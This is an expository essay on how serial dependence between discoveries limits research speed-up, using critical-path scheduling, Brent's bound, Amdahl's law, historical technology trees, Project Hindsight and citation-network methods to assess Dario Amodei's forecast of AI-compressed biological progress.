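# Serial dependence of discoveries and the depth of the technology tree

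## What is being estimated: total work, the longest chain and the limit on speed-up

Serial dependence means that one discovery has to wait for another. For example, nobody could describe bacteria before somebody had built a good enough microscope. A long chain of these dependencies sets a minimum time for any research that contains it, and hiring more researchers won't shorten that time. Writers often picture the dependencies as a "technology tree", a term used in strategy games. The depth of the tree is the number of steps in its longest chain.

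Forecasts about AI have made this a practical question. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, predicted that AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

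His argument rests on a small class of discoveries, mostly tools and techniques such as the gene editor CRISPR. He estimates that biology gets about one of these a year and that together they drive more than half of its progress. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers. The same few people keep making these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than random search. The discoveries also often came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries came from scrappy projects with little funding.

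Amodei grants that some of the discoveries have serial dependence, meaning that "you need to make discovery A first" to get the tools or knowledge for discovery B. But he writes that "many, perhaps most, are independent", so researchers could pursue a lot of them at once. He gives no count to support this, and it is a guess drawn partly from his experience as a biologist.

He chooses a factor of 10 rather than 100 because at 100 "both serial dependence and experiment times become important". A century of progress in one year would need too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and laboratories. Each experiment has a latency (the time it takes from start to finish), and researchers have to run some "irreducible" number of experiments one after another to learn what they can't deduce. For drugs that work really well, he allows about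 a year from start to finish and "a few tries".

In the same passage, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be speed-ups of at least 100 times, but he thinks every project faces a fixed delay of a few years, whatever its size. Whether that holds depends on the shape of the network of discoveries.

### The graph and its quantities

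A dependency graph has a node for every result and an arrow from each result to the later ones that needed it. It is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It is rarely a tree, because most results draw on several earlier ones. A result is a prerequisite for a later one if every route then available to the later result depended on it.

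The longest chain is worth measuring because the network has no loops. In most networks, which do have loops, the longest path between two points can pass through much of the network, so it isn't very informative. In an acyclic network it generally doesn't, as Price and Evans (2025) explain in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*. They measure length in arrows, while depth counts results, so a chain of depth 20 has length 19 on their scale. If B needed A and C needed B, a direct arrow from A to C is redundant and doesn't change the longest chain. Deleting all such arrows (transitive reduction) therefore doesn't change the depth.

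Suppose a field has 100 results, each of which takes one team one year, and the longest chain of dependent results has 20 steps. The total work, which is the time all the steps would take one after another, is 100 years. The depth is the number of steps in the longest chain, 20. The critical path is the chain that takes the most time, here 20 years. It may have fewer steps than other chains, since three ten-year clinical studies in a row would take 30 years. The parallelism ratio is total work divided by the length of the critical path, here 100/20 = 5, and it is the largest speed-up that extra workers alone can give.

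The critical path comes from industrial planning. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, date the method's beginnings to December 1956, when the chemical company DuPont started a scheduling project that it went on to develop with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. The calculation, which Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, set out, is simple. A job can start once the slowest of its prerequisites has finished, so the planner works forward from the beginning:

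t(j) = max over i of [t(i) + y(i,j)]

Here t(j) is the earliest time at which the project can reach point j, and y(i,j) is the duration of the job that leads from i to j. The value of t at the last point is the length of the critical path. Working backward from the end gives the latest time at which each job could finish without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it equals its duration, and every other job has slack.

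Kelley and Walker tried this on a 393-job plan for building a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 design and delivery items were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had left three of those seven off their own list. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, and speeding up the few critical jobs would have saved two more months for a 1% rise in direct costs.

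The critical path is much easier to find for a chemical plant than for science, because the plant's engineers knew every job before they began. Kelley and Walker thought that a version for uncertain durations would help with applied research "directed toward a well-defined objective", but they found the difficulties "partly philosophical and partly mathematical" and did not pursue them. When durations are uncertain, a critical path computed from their averages will usually be too short, because a step that needs two earlier results has to wait for the slower of the two.

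### What extra workers can do

Teams working in parallel can't finish sooner than the total work divided by the number of teams, or sooner than the length of the critical path. For ten teams in the example, these minimum times are 10 years and 20 years, so the teams need at least 20 years.

How close can they get? The computer scientist Richard Brent gave the standard answer in 1974. With P workers,

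time ≤ (total work − critical path)/P + critical path

The reasoning assumes only that no team sits idle while there is a step it could start. Whenever some teams are idle, the others must already be working on every step that is ready, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. This can happen for at most 20 years in total. The rest of the time, the work is divided among all P teams. Ten teams therefore need at most 80/10 + 20 = 28 years. A hundred teams need at most 20.8 years, and adding more would save almost nothing.

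Amdahl's law reaches the same ceiling from another direction. If an improvement affects a fraction f of the time a job takes, and makes that part s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, 80 of the 100 years lie off the critical path, so f = 0.8. With s = 10, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of about 3.6, which is 100 years divided by 28. This matches Brent's bound because Amdahl's formula assumes that everyone else waits while the serial part runs, which is the worst case for a dependency graph. Real teams can work alongside the chain, so ten of them may achieve a speed-up above 3.6, but no number of teams can exceed 5.

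Amdahl's law was originally about computers. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) defended single-processor machines against machines with many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he held that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were inherently sequential, and that this share might be halved but probably never cut to a third. That leaves a minimum sequential share of between 13% and 20%, so he put the maximum speed-up at five to seven times.

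Computer scientists have argued about the assumptions of Amdahl's law ever since. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors run bigger problems, not the same problem faster. Similarly, laboratories with more researchers finish more experiments per year, even if no single chain ends any sooner. But Amodei's claim concerns a fixed amount of progress, the amount that humans would have made in 50 to 100 years, and Amdahl's law is the right one for a fixed amount. Lu (2026) makes an objection that is more awkward for the law, which is that it assumes a fixed split between serial and parallel work. If analysis took almost no time, a laboratory might do a hundred times more of it and need fewer experiments, and the old split would then give a misleading estimate of the speed-up.

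### Three levers

Suppose that every step also runs s times faster. Total work and critical path both shrink by that factor, and the bound becomes

time ≤ (total work − critical path)/(P × s) + critical path/s

More workers, faster steps or a shorter chain would each bring this down. More workers reduce only the left-hand term. Making every step ten times faster reduces both terms by a factor of 10, whatever the graph looks like. The chain gets shorter when somebody finds a route to a later result that doesn't need the intermediate one.

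| Change to the example | Total work (years) | Critical path (years) | Ten teams need at most (years) | Unlimited teams need (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Every step ten times faster | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Longest chain cut to 10 results | 100 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

Running millions of copies of an AI system adds workers, while faster thinking shortens only the part of each step that consists of thinking. Amdahl's law therefore applies a second time, within each step. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. By the formula, doing both a hundred times faster would make the whole project only 1.05 times as fast. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the same formula to science at large and lists tasks that intelligence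 alone doesn't speed up, including sampling the ocean floor, building $10 billion telescopes and certifying aircraft as safe. To make a whole step ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of its duration, and at exactly 90% it would have to cut that part to zero.

Amodei would say that 5% is the wrong number. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human staff, and invents new methods, and is explicitly not just a tool for analysing data. Blekhman is writing about what AI improves currently, so they contradict each other less than it seems, and much of their disagreement is about how large f could become. But even a virtual biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Kelley and Walker gave each job a "crash duration", the least time it can take no matter how much the manager spends, and many steps in biology have such a minimum.

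They also noticed that as planners speed up the critical jobs, other jobs become critical. Suppose the example has a second chain of 18 results that shares no steps with the longest one. A shortcut that removes five results from the longest chain then saves two years rather than five, because the second chain becomes the longest.

This makes sense of Amodei's odd remark about 1,000 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, so he must think that its critical path, even with AI's help, is longer than a year. If chains grew in proportion to progress, a millennium of progress would take more than ten years, which rules out 5 to 10. His two views are consistent only if the graph gets wider much faster than it gets deeper, or if AI finds shortcuts on a large scale. This seems useful to me because researchers can look for the same pattern in past science.

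In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects from the other side, complaining that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does answer briefly in a footnote to his essay, saying that AI will probably keep improving itself but that other limits will increasingly determine how much that is worth. A still smarter system couldn't speed up a cell culture, but it might find a way to do without one, which is the strongest point in the objection's favor.

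### Labour or chains

The ratio of 5 compares unlimited teams with a single team, but no field of science has only one. If the field in the example already has ten teams and takes 28 years, unlimited teams would cut that to 20, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If it has only two teams, it takes 50 to 60 years, and the speed-up would be 2.5 to 3 times. How much AI workers could speed up a field therefore depends on whether it is now limited by a shortage of labour or by its longest chain of dependent discoveries.

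The number of researchers in a field doesn't show whether its progress is limited by the total work or by the longest chain of dependent discoveries. Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* cites a finding by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb that sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times more researchers in 2014 than in 1971. This could mean that each generation of chips has to wait for the one before, so extra people add little. Or each generation may simply have taken 18 times more work, in which case the industry was limited by labour all along and another large batch of researchers would have speeded it up.

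A field can also be badly understaffed and still gain only modestly from more staff. One of Kelley and Walker's schedules required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Adjusting the schedule for 8 mechanics lengthened the critical path by only about 20%, presumably because much of the mechanics' work had slack.

Amodei's evidence is weak, but it suggests that labour was the constraint. If CRISPR editing could have been developed years earlier, the delay came from nobody having had the idea, not from a missing prerequisite.

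### What "must come first" means

All of this arithmetic takes the arrows as given, and people draw them for quite different reasons.

Some dependence is logical. A proof uses a lemma, a smaller theorem that somebody has to prove first, but the main theorem may have another proof that doesn't need that lemma. Other dependence is practical. A measurement needs an instrument, and builders have to put up the forms before they pour the concrete. A practical dependence can be as strict as a logical one for decades, until a new method can do what the old instrument did.

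Sometimes one thing happened before another without being needed for it. Kelley and Walker describe three jobs, A, B and C, that could all go on at once except that they need the same crew. A planner could write "A, then B, then C" into the diagram, but the five other orders would work equally well. Kelley and Walker advise against writing in any order, because a planner who did so "would never really know the true scheduling possibilities". Similarly, a laboratory with one team may study first one protein and then another, though with a second team it could have studied both at once.

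One result is a prerequisite for another only if the dependence is logical or practical, given the routes available at the time. Historical order is much easier to observe, however. Price and Evans note that the arrows in acyclic networks most commonly get their direction from time, as when papers cite older papers. The data already include dates, but showing that a later result needed an earlier one takes an argument about what else its discoverers could have done. Mistaking historical order for dependence can make the estimated limit on speed-up too low. If three links in the example's longest chain were accidents of timing, and dropping them left no chain longer than 17 results, extra workers could speed up discovery by a factor of at most 5.9 instead of 5. Missing a prerequisite that nobody wrote down can make the estimated limit too high.

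## Listing prerequisites by hand from the historical record

The most direct way to find out what a discovery depended on is to read its history and work backward. A historian picks an invention, lists the earlier results that went into it, does the same for each of those results, and stops at some agreed date. The hard parts are deciding how big a step should be and whether the inventors could have managed without each result on the list.

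### Looking for other routes

Weather forecasting shows how hard it can be to decide what inventors needed. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who is building a graph of the whole history of technology by hand, claims in the magazine Asterisk that forecasts were impossible before the telegraph, because messages travelled more slowly than the air masses they would have described. But forecasters only needed some way to send a message faster than the weather, and from the 1790s France had optical telegraphs, lines of towers whose operators relayed signals by sight. These didn't work at night or in fog. If they would still have been good enough, forecasting needed a telegraph of either kind, and the electric telegraph wasn't a strict prerequisite.

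A list of prerequisites should therefore distinguish "all of these" from "any one of these". Some strategy games already do this. Ghys's *Technology Trees* compares four of them, including Civilization IV. In that game, the compass requires both iron working and sailing, while animal husbandry requires either hunting or agriculture.

Alternatives change the arithmetic of the critical path. With several routes, the last step can start as soon as any one of them is complete, so Kelley and Walker's formula becomes

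t(j) = min over routes r of { max over i in r of [t(i) + y(i,j)] }

where each route r is a full set of prerequisites that would be enough without the others. Suppose one route needs two results that arrive in years 6 and 9, another needs a single result that arrives in year 7, and the last step takes a year either way. The new result can arrive in year 8. A historian who knew only the first route, or who listed all three results as requirements, would put it at year 10. Mistaking "any of" for "all of" can make a chain look too long but never too short.

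A second route also saves no time if it runs through the same slow step. In Civilization IV, nationalism requires either philosophy or divine right, but both require mysticism. Ghys follows this chain through ten technologies, from mysticism to plastics and then robotics, and asks, "No robotics without mysticism?" Soren Johnson, the game's lead designer, pinned slips of paper for about 80 innovations to a cork board and joined them with rubber bands. The chain is there for the players, who "need a strong sense of deterministic progression", as Johnson told Ghys.

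### How step size changes the depth

Fortier-Dubois traces the movie camera back to the gun. Thomas Edison and William Dickson invented the first movie camera, the kinetograph, in 1891. Two years earlier, Edison had met Étienne-Jules Marey, a French scientist who photographed movement with a camera shaped like a gun. Marey took his inspiration from the astronomer Pierre Janssen, whose "photographic revolver" of 1874 took pictures of Venus crossing the Sun. Janssen's rotating mechanism came from Samuel Colt's revolver, which improved on revolving guns of the 1500s. Those earlier guns go back to cannons and, before them, to Chinese gunpowder of the 800s.

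The depth of this chain depends on how finely somebody chops it up:

| Size of step | Chain | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Broad technologies | Gunpowder, guns, movie camera | 3 |
| Named inventions | Gunpowder, cannon, revolving gun, Colt's revolver, Janssen's camera, Marey's camera, kinetograph | 7 |
| Named inventions and intermediate designs | The same seven, with the volley gun (several barrels mounted together) between the cannon and the revolving gun | 8 |

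Counting every prototype in Edison's laboratory as a separate step could make the chain even longer. So a depth means little unless the step size is stated, and we can't compare two graphs by counting steps if their step sizes differ.

Measuring the chain in years helps, because splitting a step doesn't make it take longer and can even shorten the critical path. Suppose project B follows project A and each takes four years, which gives a depth of 2 and a critical path of eight years. If each project actually consists of two two-year halves, and the first half of B needs only the first half of A, one team can finish A while another starts B, and the second half of B follows. The depth rises to 3, but the critical path falls to six years. Listing coarse steps misses work that could have overlapped, so it tends to make the limit on speed-up look lower than it is.

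If the steps are too coarse, the graph can contain loops. In *Historical Tech Tree*, a 2025 forum thread started by louisfd94 about Fortier-Dubois's graph, one commenter compares materials science and the rest of science to interlocking gears that drive each other in alternating steps. A graph with one node for "metallurgy" and one for "machine tools" would need arrows in both directions, so it would have no longest chain. Splitting metallurgy into successive metals and machine tools into successive machines removes the loop.

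The link from guns to the movie camera also fails the test of necessity. Fortier-Dubois says only that Marey "likely" inspired Edison. Eadweard Muybridge had already photographed a galloping horse in 1878, using a row of separate cameras with no revolving parts, so photographers had a way to capture movement that didn't come from guns. The kinetograph did need flexible film, which George Eastman's company began to sell in 1889, but film isn't in the chain of guns. The chain is a good account of who inspired whom, but it is nearly useless for estimating how soon somebody could have built a movie camera.

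### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department made the first big attempt at this kind of tracing in the 1960s, because it wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor to find science or technology that the older one hadn't used. They then traced each novelty back to "events", each of which ran from a new idea to the first demonstration that it was feasible. The teams wanted each event to be short enough to fall under a single manager or funding policy.

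The teams documented 710 events, all since 1945. Each had about three months, and none thought it had found everything. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many.

Hindsight became famous for how few of its events came from basic research. The teams classed 91% of events as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a particular problem. The National Science Foundation, which funds that kind of research, did not welcome the result and commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules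 in a frozen gas). About 70% of its events were "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

Critics of Hindsight mostly blamed its short time window. TRACES went back to the 1850s, and its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of its nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Isenson admitted that some undirected research had taken 20 years or more to be used in a weapon, while directed basic research had taken about nine, so a search that went back only to 1945 would inevitably miss much of the undirected research.

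But the window can't explain the whole disagreement. If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, it would have kept about 21 nonmission events out of every 100 events of all kinds. It would also have kept at least 19 others, assuming development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to about half, still far above 0.3%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Hindsight compared every weapon with its predecessor, which left out all the knowledge the two had in common, whereas TRACES picked new civilian technologies. TRACES stopped at the moment of innovation, but Hindsight continued through development, when engineers solve many small problems. Each TRACES team classified its events independently, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's. Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, which is a reason not to trust either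 percentage very far.

For the limit on speed-up, an event's position in the graph matters more than either percentage, because even a rare kind of event can hold up everything after it. Project Hindsight found that many of the systems it studied relied on transistors, and Isenson thought it hardly likely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

A graph of prerequisites can reasonably start at a chosen date, as long as it is componly compared with graphs that cover the same length of time. Anyone who asks how fast the next century of progress could go takes today's knowledge as given, so a fair historical comparison would start in, say, 1920 and ignore all earlier chains of prerequisites.

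Isenson, who worked on Project Hindsight, understood that development of at least three systems, the Bullpup missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Lance missile, had begun only after somebody gave an assurance that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events showed that not all of it did. For Lance, 41% of the events came after development had started, and for the Minuteman II missile the figure was 60%. If engineers couldn't list the prerequisites of a machine they were about to build, a historian working decades later from published accounts will probably miss many too.

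The teams also did not set out to record cases where different systems had used different technologies for the same purpose. Isenson thought there were too few to matter. Hindsight's traces therefore show what the designers used, but little about what else they could have used. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) draw on a later series of similar studies, covering the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles, but they were looking for the factors that make a development programme succeed.

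### The historical tech tree

Fortier-Dubois's graph, the historical tech tree, runs from stone tools to robotaxis. He gives a technology its own node if it has a Wikipedia page and makes something new possible, and he normally dates it to the first practical version. Where several people invented the same thing independently, he usually shows only the first invention. He collected the links between technologies by reading, mostly on Wikipedia, rather than extracting them automatically, because he wanted to understand the history himself.

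His steps are much bigger than Hindsight's. Most of the weapons in Hindsight drew on 100 to 150 new contributions since 1945 alone. A commenter in louisfd94's thread, who used GPT-5 to write a counting script, reported that in August 2025 the tree gave the Moon landing just 242 ancestors in all of history and the robotaxi 253, the most of any entry. A count of ancestors gives only an upper limit on depth. The longest chain ending in the robotaxi can have at most 254 steps, and it would have that many only if all its ancestors formed a single chain.

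When he wrote about the tree in Asterisk, it had over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links, or about 1.1 links per technology. Roughly a year after its release in May 2025, he told New Books Network, in *The Universal Tech Tree*, that it had grown to 2,250 technologies and 3,000 links. He had added about 700 technologies and 1,300 links, or nearly two links per new technology. Either many of the earlier entries lacked links or the newer ones are unusually well connected. The first explanation seems likelier. He says the tree is still far from complete, and missing links can only make the longest chain look too short.

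Other arrows inflate the depth estimate. beSpacific's *Historical tech tree* reproduces his description of the links, which include "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations, and so on". A chain that includes an inspiration, such as the one from Colt to Edison, can be longer than any chain of real prerequisites. To get a useful depth from the tree, somebody would have to check each link and record why the later technology needed the earlier one. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026), which extracts links automatically from scientific papers, has an optional field for this explanation.

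### Common errors and how to spot them

Historians easily overlook enabling technologies such as metalworking and precision machining, because these improve gradually and rarely have a famous inventor. A complicated machine with no listed predecessors is a sign of such an omission. Commenters noticed that the gas turbine had none in the tree. In reply to a similar complaint, Fortier-Dubois said that when a node has no predecessors or no successors, this is "almost always just missing data".

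A single node can also hide a long chain of steps. The tree has one node for the screw-cutting lathe. Two commenters in louisfd94's thread describe a design by Leonardo da Vinci in which two existing screws guide the tool that cuts a third. The new screw's error is roughly the average of theirs, so it can be more accurate than either. The machinist then puts the new screws into the machine and cuts better ones. Each round needs screws from the previous round, so building more lathes would not speed up the process.

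Regional bias shows up as dead ends clustered in one part of the world. Chinese writing led nowhere in the tree until a commenter complained and Fortier-Dubois added the missing link to woodblock printing. Crafts can also be underrepresented. Another commenter pointed out that clothing had a single entry, although a T-shirt and an arctic jacket depend on very different techniques. Omitting regions may affect the length of the longest chain less than the size of the graph, but it also hides cases where people in two regions reached the same result in different ways, which would show that neither way was a prerequisite.

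Knowing the outcome causes the opposite error, because it makes the route that people took look like the only one. Hindsight's teams studied only research that had ended up in a working weapon, so they never looked at failed projects or at rival designs that might have worked. A graph in which every result has exactly one set of prerequisites probably contains this error. Ghys notes that scholars now generally reject the idea that technology follows an inevitable course, though it survives in games.

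Using dates from the distant past also risks circular reasoning. Where records are poor, historians judge whether a society could have had a technology partly by assuming the order in which technologies must have appeared. Their dates are then not independent evidence for that order.

### Did discoveries arrive as soon as they could?

If missing prerequisites hold a discovery back, it should appear soon after the last of them, and several people should often make it at about the same time. Simultaneous discoveries are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that such multiple discoveries are the normal case in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others gave up when they heard the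 news.

The main reply is that chance alone would produce many multiples. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 370 apples would meet only one hand, about 260 would meet two or more, and about 370 would meet none. Frequent multiples are therefore compatible with a large stock of discoveries that are ready to be made but that nobody has made.

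Close timing is better evidence of a recently met prerequisite than the number of multiples is. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, which would be a strange coincidence if telephones had been feasible for a century. Something must have changed shortly before, but it needn't have been a prerequisite. Both men had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted, so demand may explain the timing just as well as new knowledge does.

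Light-emitting diodes are harder to interpret. Texas Instruments and General Electric both invented one in 1962, which looks like a case of prerequisites that had just fallen into place. But the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had made a working one in 1927. A defender of Merton could answer that Losev's faint glow and the 1962 devices, which used new semiconductor materials, were different inventions. That may be right, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the size of the step. (Losev's diode is also a case of a published result that others ignored, which is a different cause of delay.)

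Some inventions came surprisingly late. The Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and glass-blowing dates from about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. On this evidence, the hourglass came about 1,300 years after its last obvious prerequisite.

The prerequisites may not have been in place. A former archaeologist in the forum thread explains that early glassmakers followed fixed recipes they didn't understand and depended on sand from particular places in Syria and Egypt. Few workshops may therefore have been able to make blown glass, and making a good hourglass might have taken more than that skill. Hourglasses may also have existed earlier but broken without leaving a trace. These explanations could shorten the gap by centuries, but they probably don't remove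 it.

The bicycle has a similar history. The modern "safety bicycle" dates from 1885, the same year as the first petrol-driven car. It used a chain drive and light steel parts, which manufacturers had only recently learned to make well and cheaply, so its date isn't very surprising. But the draisine, a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet, dates from 1817, and a good cartwright could probably have built one centuries earlier, though bad roads would have made it less useful.

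The gap between a discovery and the latest prerequisite on its list is a rough guide to whether the discovery had to wait for that prerequisite. Physicists used Scotch tape to isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, but the tape had existed since 1930, so it clearly wasn't what delayed them. A long gap means that the list is incomplete or that nobody had tried the idea or wanted the result. A short gap is only weak evidence that the discovery depended on the prerequisite, since the timing could be a coincidence. If no prerequisite was missing during a long gap, as may have been true of CRISPR editing, those years don't belong on the critical path.

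Price's apples also suggest how this would change with more researchers. With three men for every apple, only about 50 of the 1,000 apples would go unpicked, compared with about 370 before. The model assumes every apple is equally easy to reach, whereas the hourglass suggests some ideas are much harder to notice than others. But if the model is even roughly right, a large increase in the number of researchers, human or artificial, would first clear a backlog of overdue discoveries. After that, new results would arrive about as fast as their prerequisites allowed.

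## Measuring chain length in citations and patents

Fortier-Dubois collected about 3,000 links between technologies by reading about them. The reference lists of papers and patents contain many millions of links. A computer can turn these lists into a graph with hundreds of thousands of nodes and quickly find its longest chain. But that chain helps estimate a limit on speed-up only if citations tend to mark real prerequisites, and many don't.

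### Do citations match the history?

In 1964, Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, tested with Irving Sher and Richard Torpie whether citations show which discoveries depended on earlier ones. They drew the history of DNA in Isaac Asimov's book *The Genetic Code* as a network of about 40 events, linking two events wherever Asimov described one as depending on the other. Then they checked whether the papers behind the later events cited the papers behind the earlier ones. Citations confirmed about 65% of Asimov's links and also connected some events that he had not.

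This is a decent result on a fairly easy test. The team began with work that a historian had picked out as important, and a citation between two landmark papers is more likely to matter than an average one. Asimov was also describing influence, so a confirmed link suggests that one scientist used another's work, but it doesn't rule out other routes to the same discovery. Some of the missing 35% may not be a problem, though. If biologists learned of an old result from a review article, they may have cited the review instead, and a chain of two citations would still lead back to the result.

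The average citation looks like weaker evidence that one work depended on another. Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite (2020), in *The Longest Path in the Price Model*, point to evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70% of a typical bibliography. Some of this evidence comes from misprints. The same wrong page number can appear in many reference lists, which suggests that authors copied the reference from one another without looking at the original. An author who copies a reference may still have read the paper, so the 70% figure is rough.

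The two percentages could both be right, because the 65% is the share of a historian's links that also appear as citations, while the 70% is the share of citations that may not reflect direct use. If both are right, citations include most of the real dependencies, mixed with more than twice as many other links.

### From reference lists to the longest chain

Researchers start by collecting documents, either from an entire database or by following references back from one end point, such as the approval of a vaccine. Then they remove loops. In principle documents cite only earlier ones, but two groups may cite each other's unpublished drafts, and a patent can gain references to newer papers while the patent office examines it. Loops are rare. Ho, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Order in Innovation*, found that 0.07% of the links in their vaccine networks belonged to one. They deleted a link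 from each loop until none remained. The choice of link is arbitrary, though, and a deleted link might have been part of the longest chain.

Suppose a vaccine approval V cites papers A, B and D. Paper A cites C, and both B and C cite D. The direct link from V to D is redundant because V also leads to D through the other papers. Transitive reduction deletes that link and leaves two chains, V–A–C–D and V–B–D.

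The height of a document is the number of links in the longest path from V back to it. Its depth is the number of links in the longest path from it back to the oldest documents. (This kind of depth belongs to a single document. The depth of the whole graph is still the number of documents in its longest chain, here four.) Ho and his colleagues' measure of how close a document lies to a longest path, which they call criticality, combines the two:

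c = h_max − h − d

Here h_max is the greatest height in the network, h is the document's height and d is its depth.

| Document | Height | Depth | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every document with a criticality of zero lies on a longest path. Paper B has a criticality of 1, so adding one more paper between B and D would not lengthen the longest chain. Criticality is therefore the slack in Kelley and Walker's method, counted in steps instead of days. Because the graph has no loops, a computer can find all the heights in one pass through the documents and all the depths in another, so it can easily handle even millions of patents.

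Transitive reduction shows how many of a network's links are redundant. James Clough, Tim Evans and two colleagues reported in 2015 that it removed most of the links between physics papers but only a small share of those between patents. Academics like to cite a classic along with the recent papers that build on it. Patent applicants have a reason to cite sparingly, since every reference to earlier work can make their invention look less new.

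Transitive reduction removes redundant links without establishing which route the knowledge actually took. Authors probably didn't use many of these links, because copying a reference from a paper that you also cite creates a redundant link. But if V's developers took everything they needed from D and cited A only out of politeness, transitive reduction would still delete the link between V and D and keep the one between V and A.

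The last step is to compare the result with a null model, an artificial network in which links follow the order of time but are otherwise random. Any large network will contain some long chains. If a chain of 60 papers is no longer than random citations would produce, its length doesn't show how sequential the science was. Clough and his colleagues compared their reduced networks with artificial ones and found differences, so real citations have some structure beyond chance. Ho and his colleagues do not make this comparison for the lengths of their vaccine chains.

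### Why the shortest path misleads

Network scientists usually measure the distance between two nodes by the shortest path. For citations, this mostly measures how far back authors like to reach in a single reference. Evans and colleagues use their own paper as an example. It cites a 1965 article directly, so the shortest path between the two has length one, but they had learned most of what they knew about that article from later work, including a textbook, and reread the original only to check a detail.

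Shi, Tseng and Adamic (2009), in *Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks*, measured shortest paths in two collections of computing papers. Where one paper could be reached from another by following citations, the average distance was 7.6 steps in one collection and 6.3 in the other. The largest distance was 32. This maximum is more useful than the averages because the longest path between two papers must be at least as long as the shortest. Computing papers published between 1920 and 2005 therefore contain a chain of at least 33 documents, though each document did not necessarily depend on the one before.

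Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones also used shortest paths in the best-known study of the distance between patents and science, published in *Science* in 2017. They analyzed 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They found that 61% of the patents led back to at least one article through some chain of citations, and that 80% of the articles that had been cited at least once led forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. This is good evidence that inventors draw on research, often directly. But by this measure, a patent that cites a recent paper on gene editing is one step from science, even if that paper builds on a chain of 50 earlier ones.

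The longest path between two points in a network can be much longer than the shortest. In an artificial network of 100,000 points, Price and Evans found that the shortest path between two opposite corners averaged about 90 links and the longest about 622.

### Main path analysis

The most popular way to pick out an important chain of papers is main path analysis, which Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced in 1989 using the DNA network from Garfield's test. It gives each link a weight equal to the number of complete paths that run through it. If two paths lead from the start of the network to paper D, paper E cites D, and two paths lead on from E to the end, the link between D and E has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The main path is the one whose links have the largest total weight. A link on almost every path may mark a bottleneck in the network, perhaps a new instrument that many later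 results needed.

The number of paths grows very rapidly with the size of the network. In the artificial network of 100,000 points, the weights had up to 271 digits. Price and Evans therefore tried a version that uses logarithms, and then compared both versions with plain longest paths in 22 real networks, including US patents, physics journals, Supreme Court decisions and the eight vaccine networks of Ho and his colleagues. In 20 of the 22, every node on the logarithmic main path was also on a longest path. The longest paths included a smaller share of the nodes on the traditional main path, with 82% for US patents and only 5% for a dengue vaccine. Price and Evans saw no advantage in main path analysis over the simpler method.

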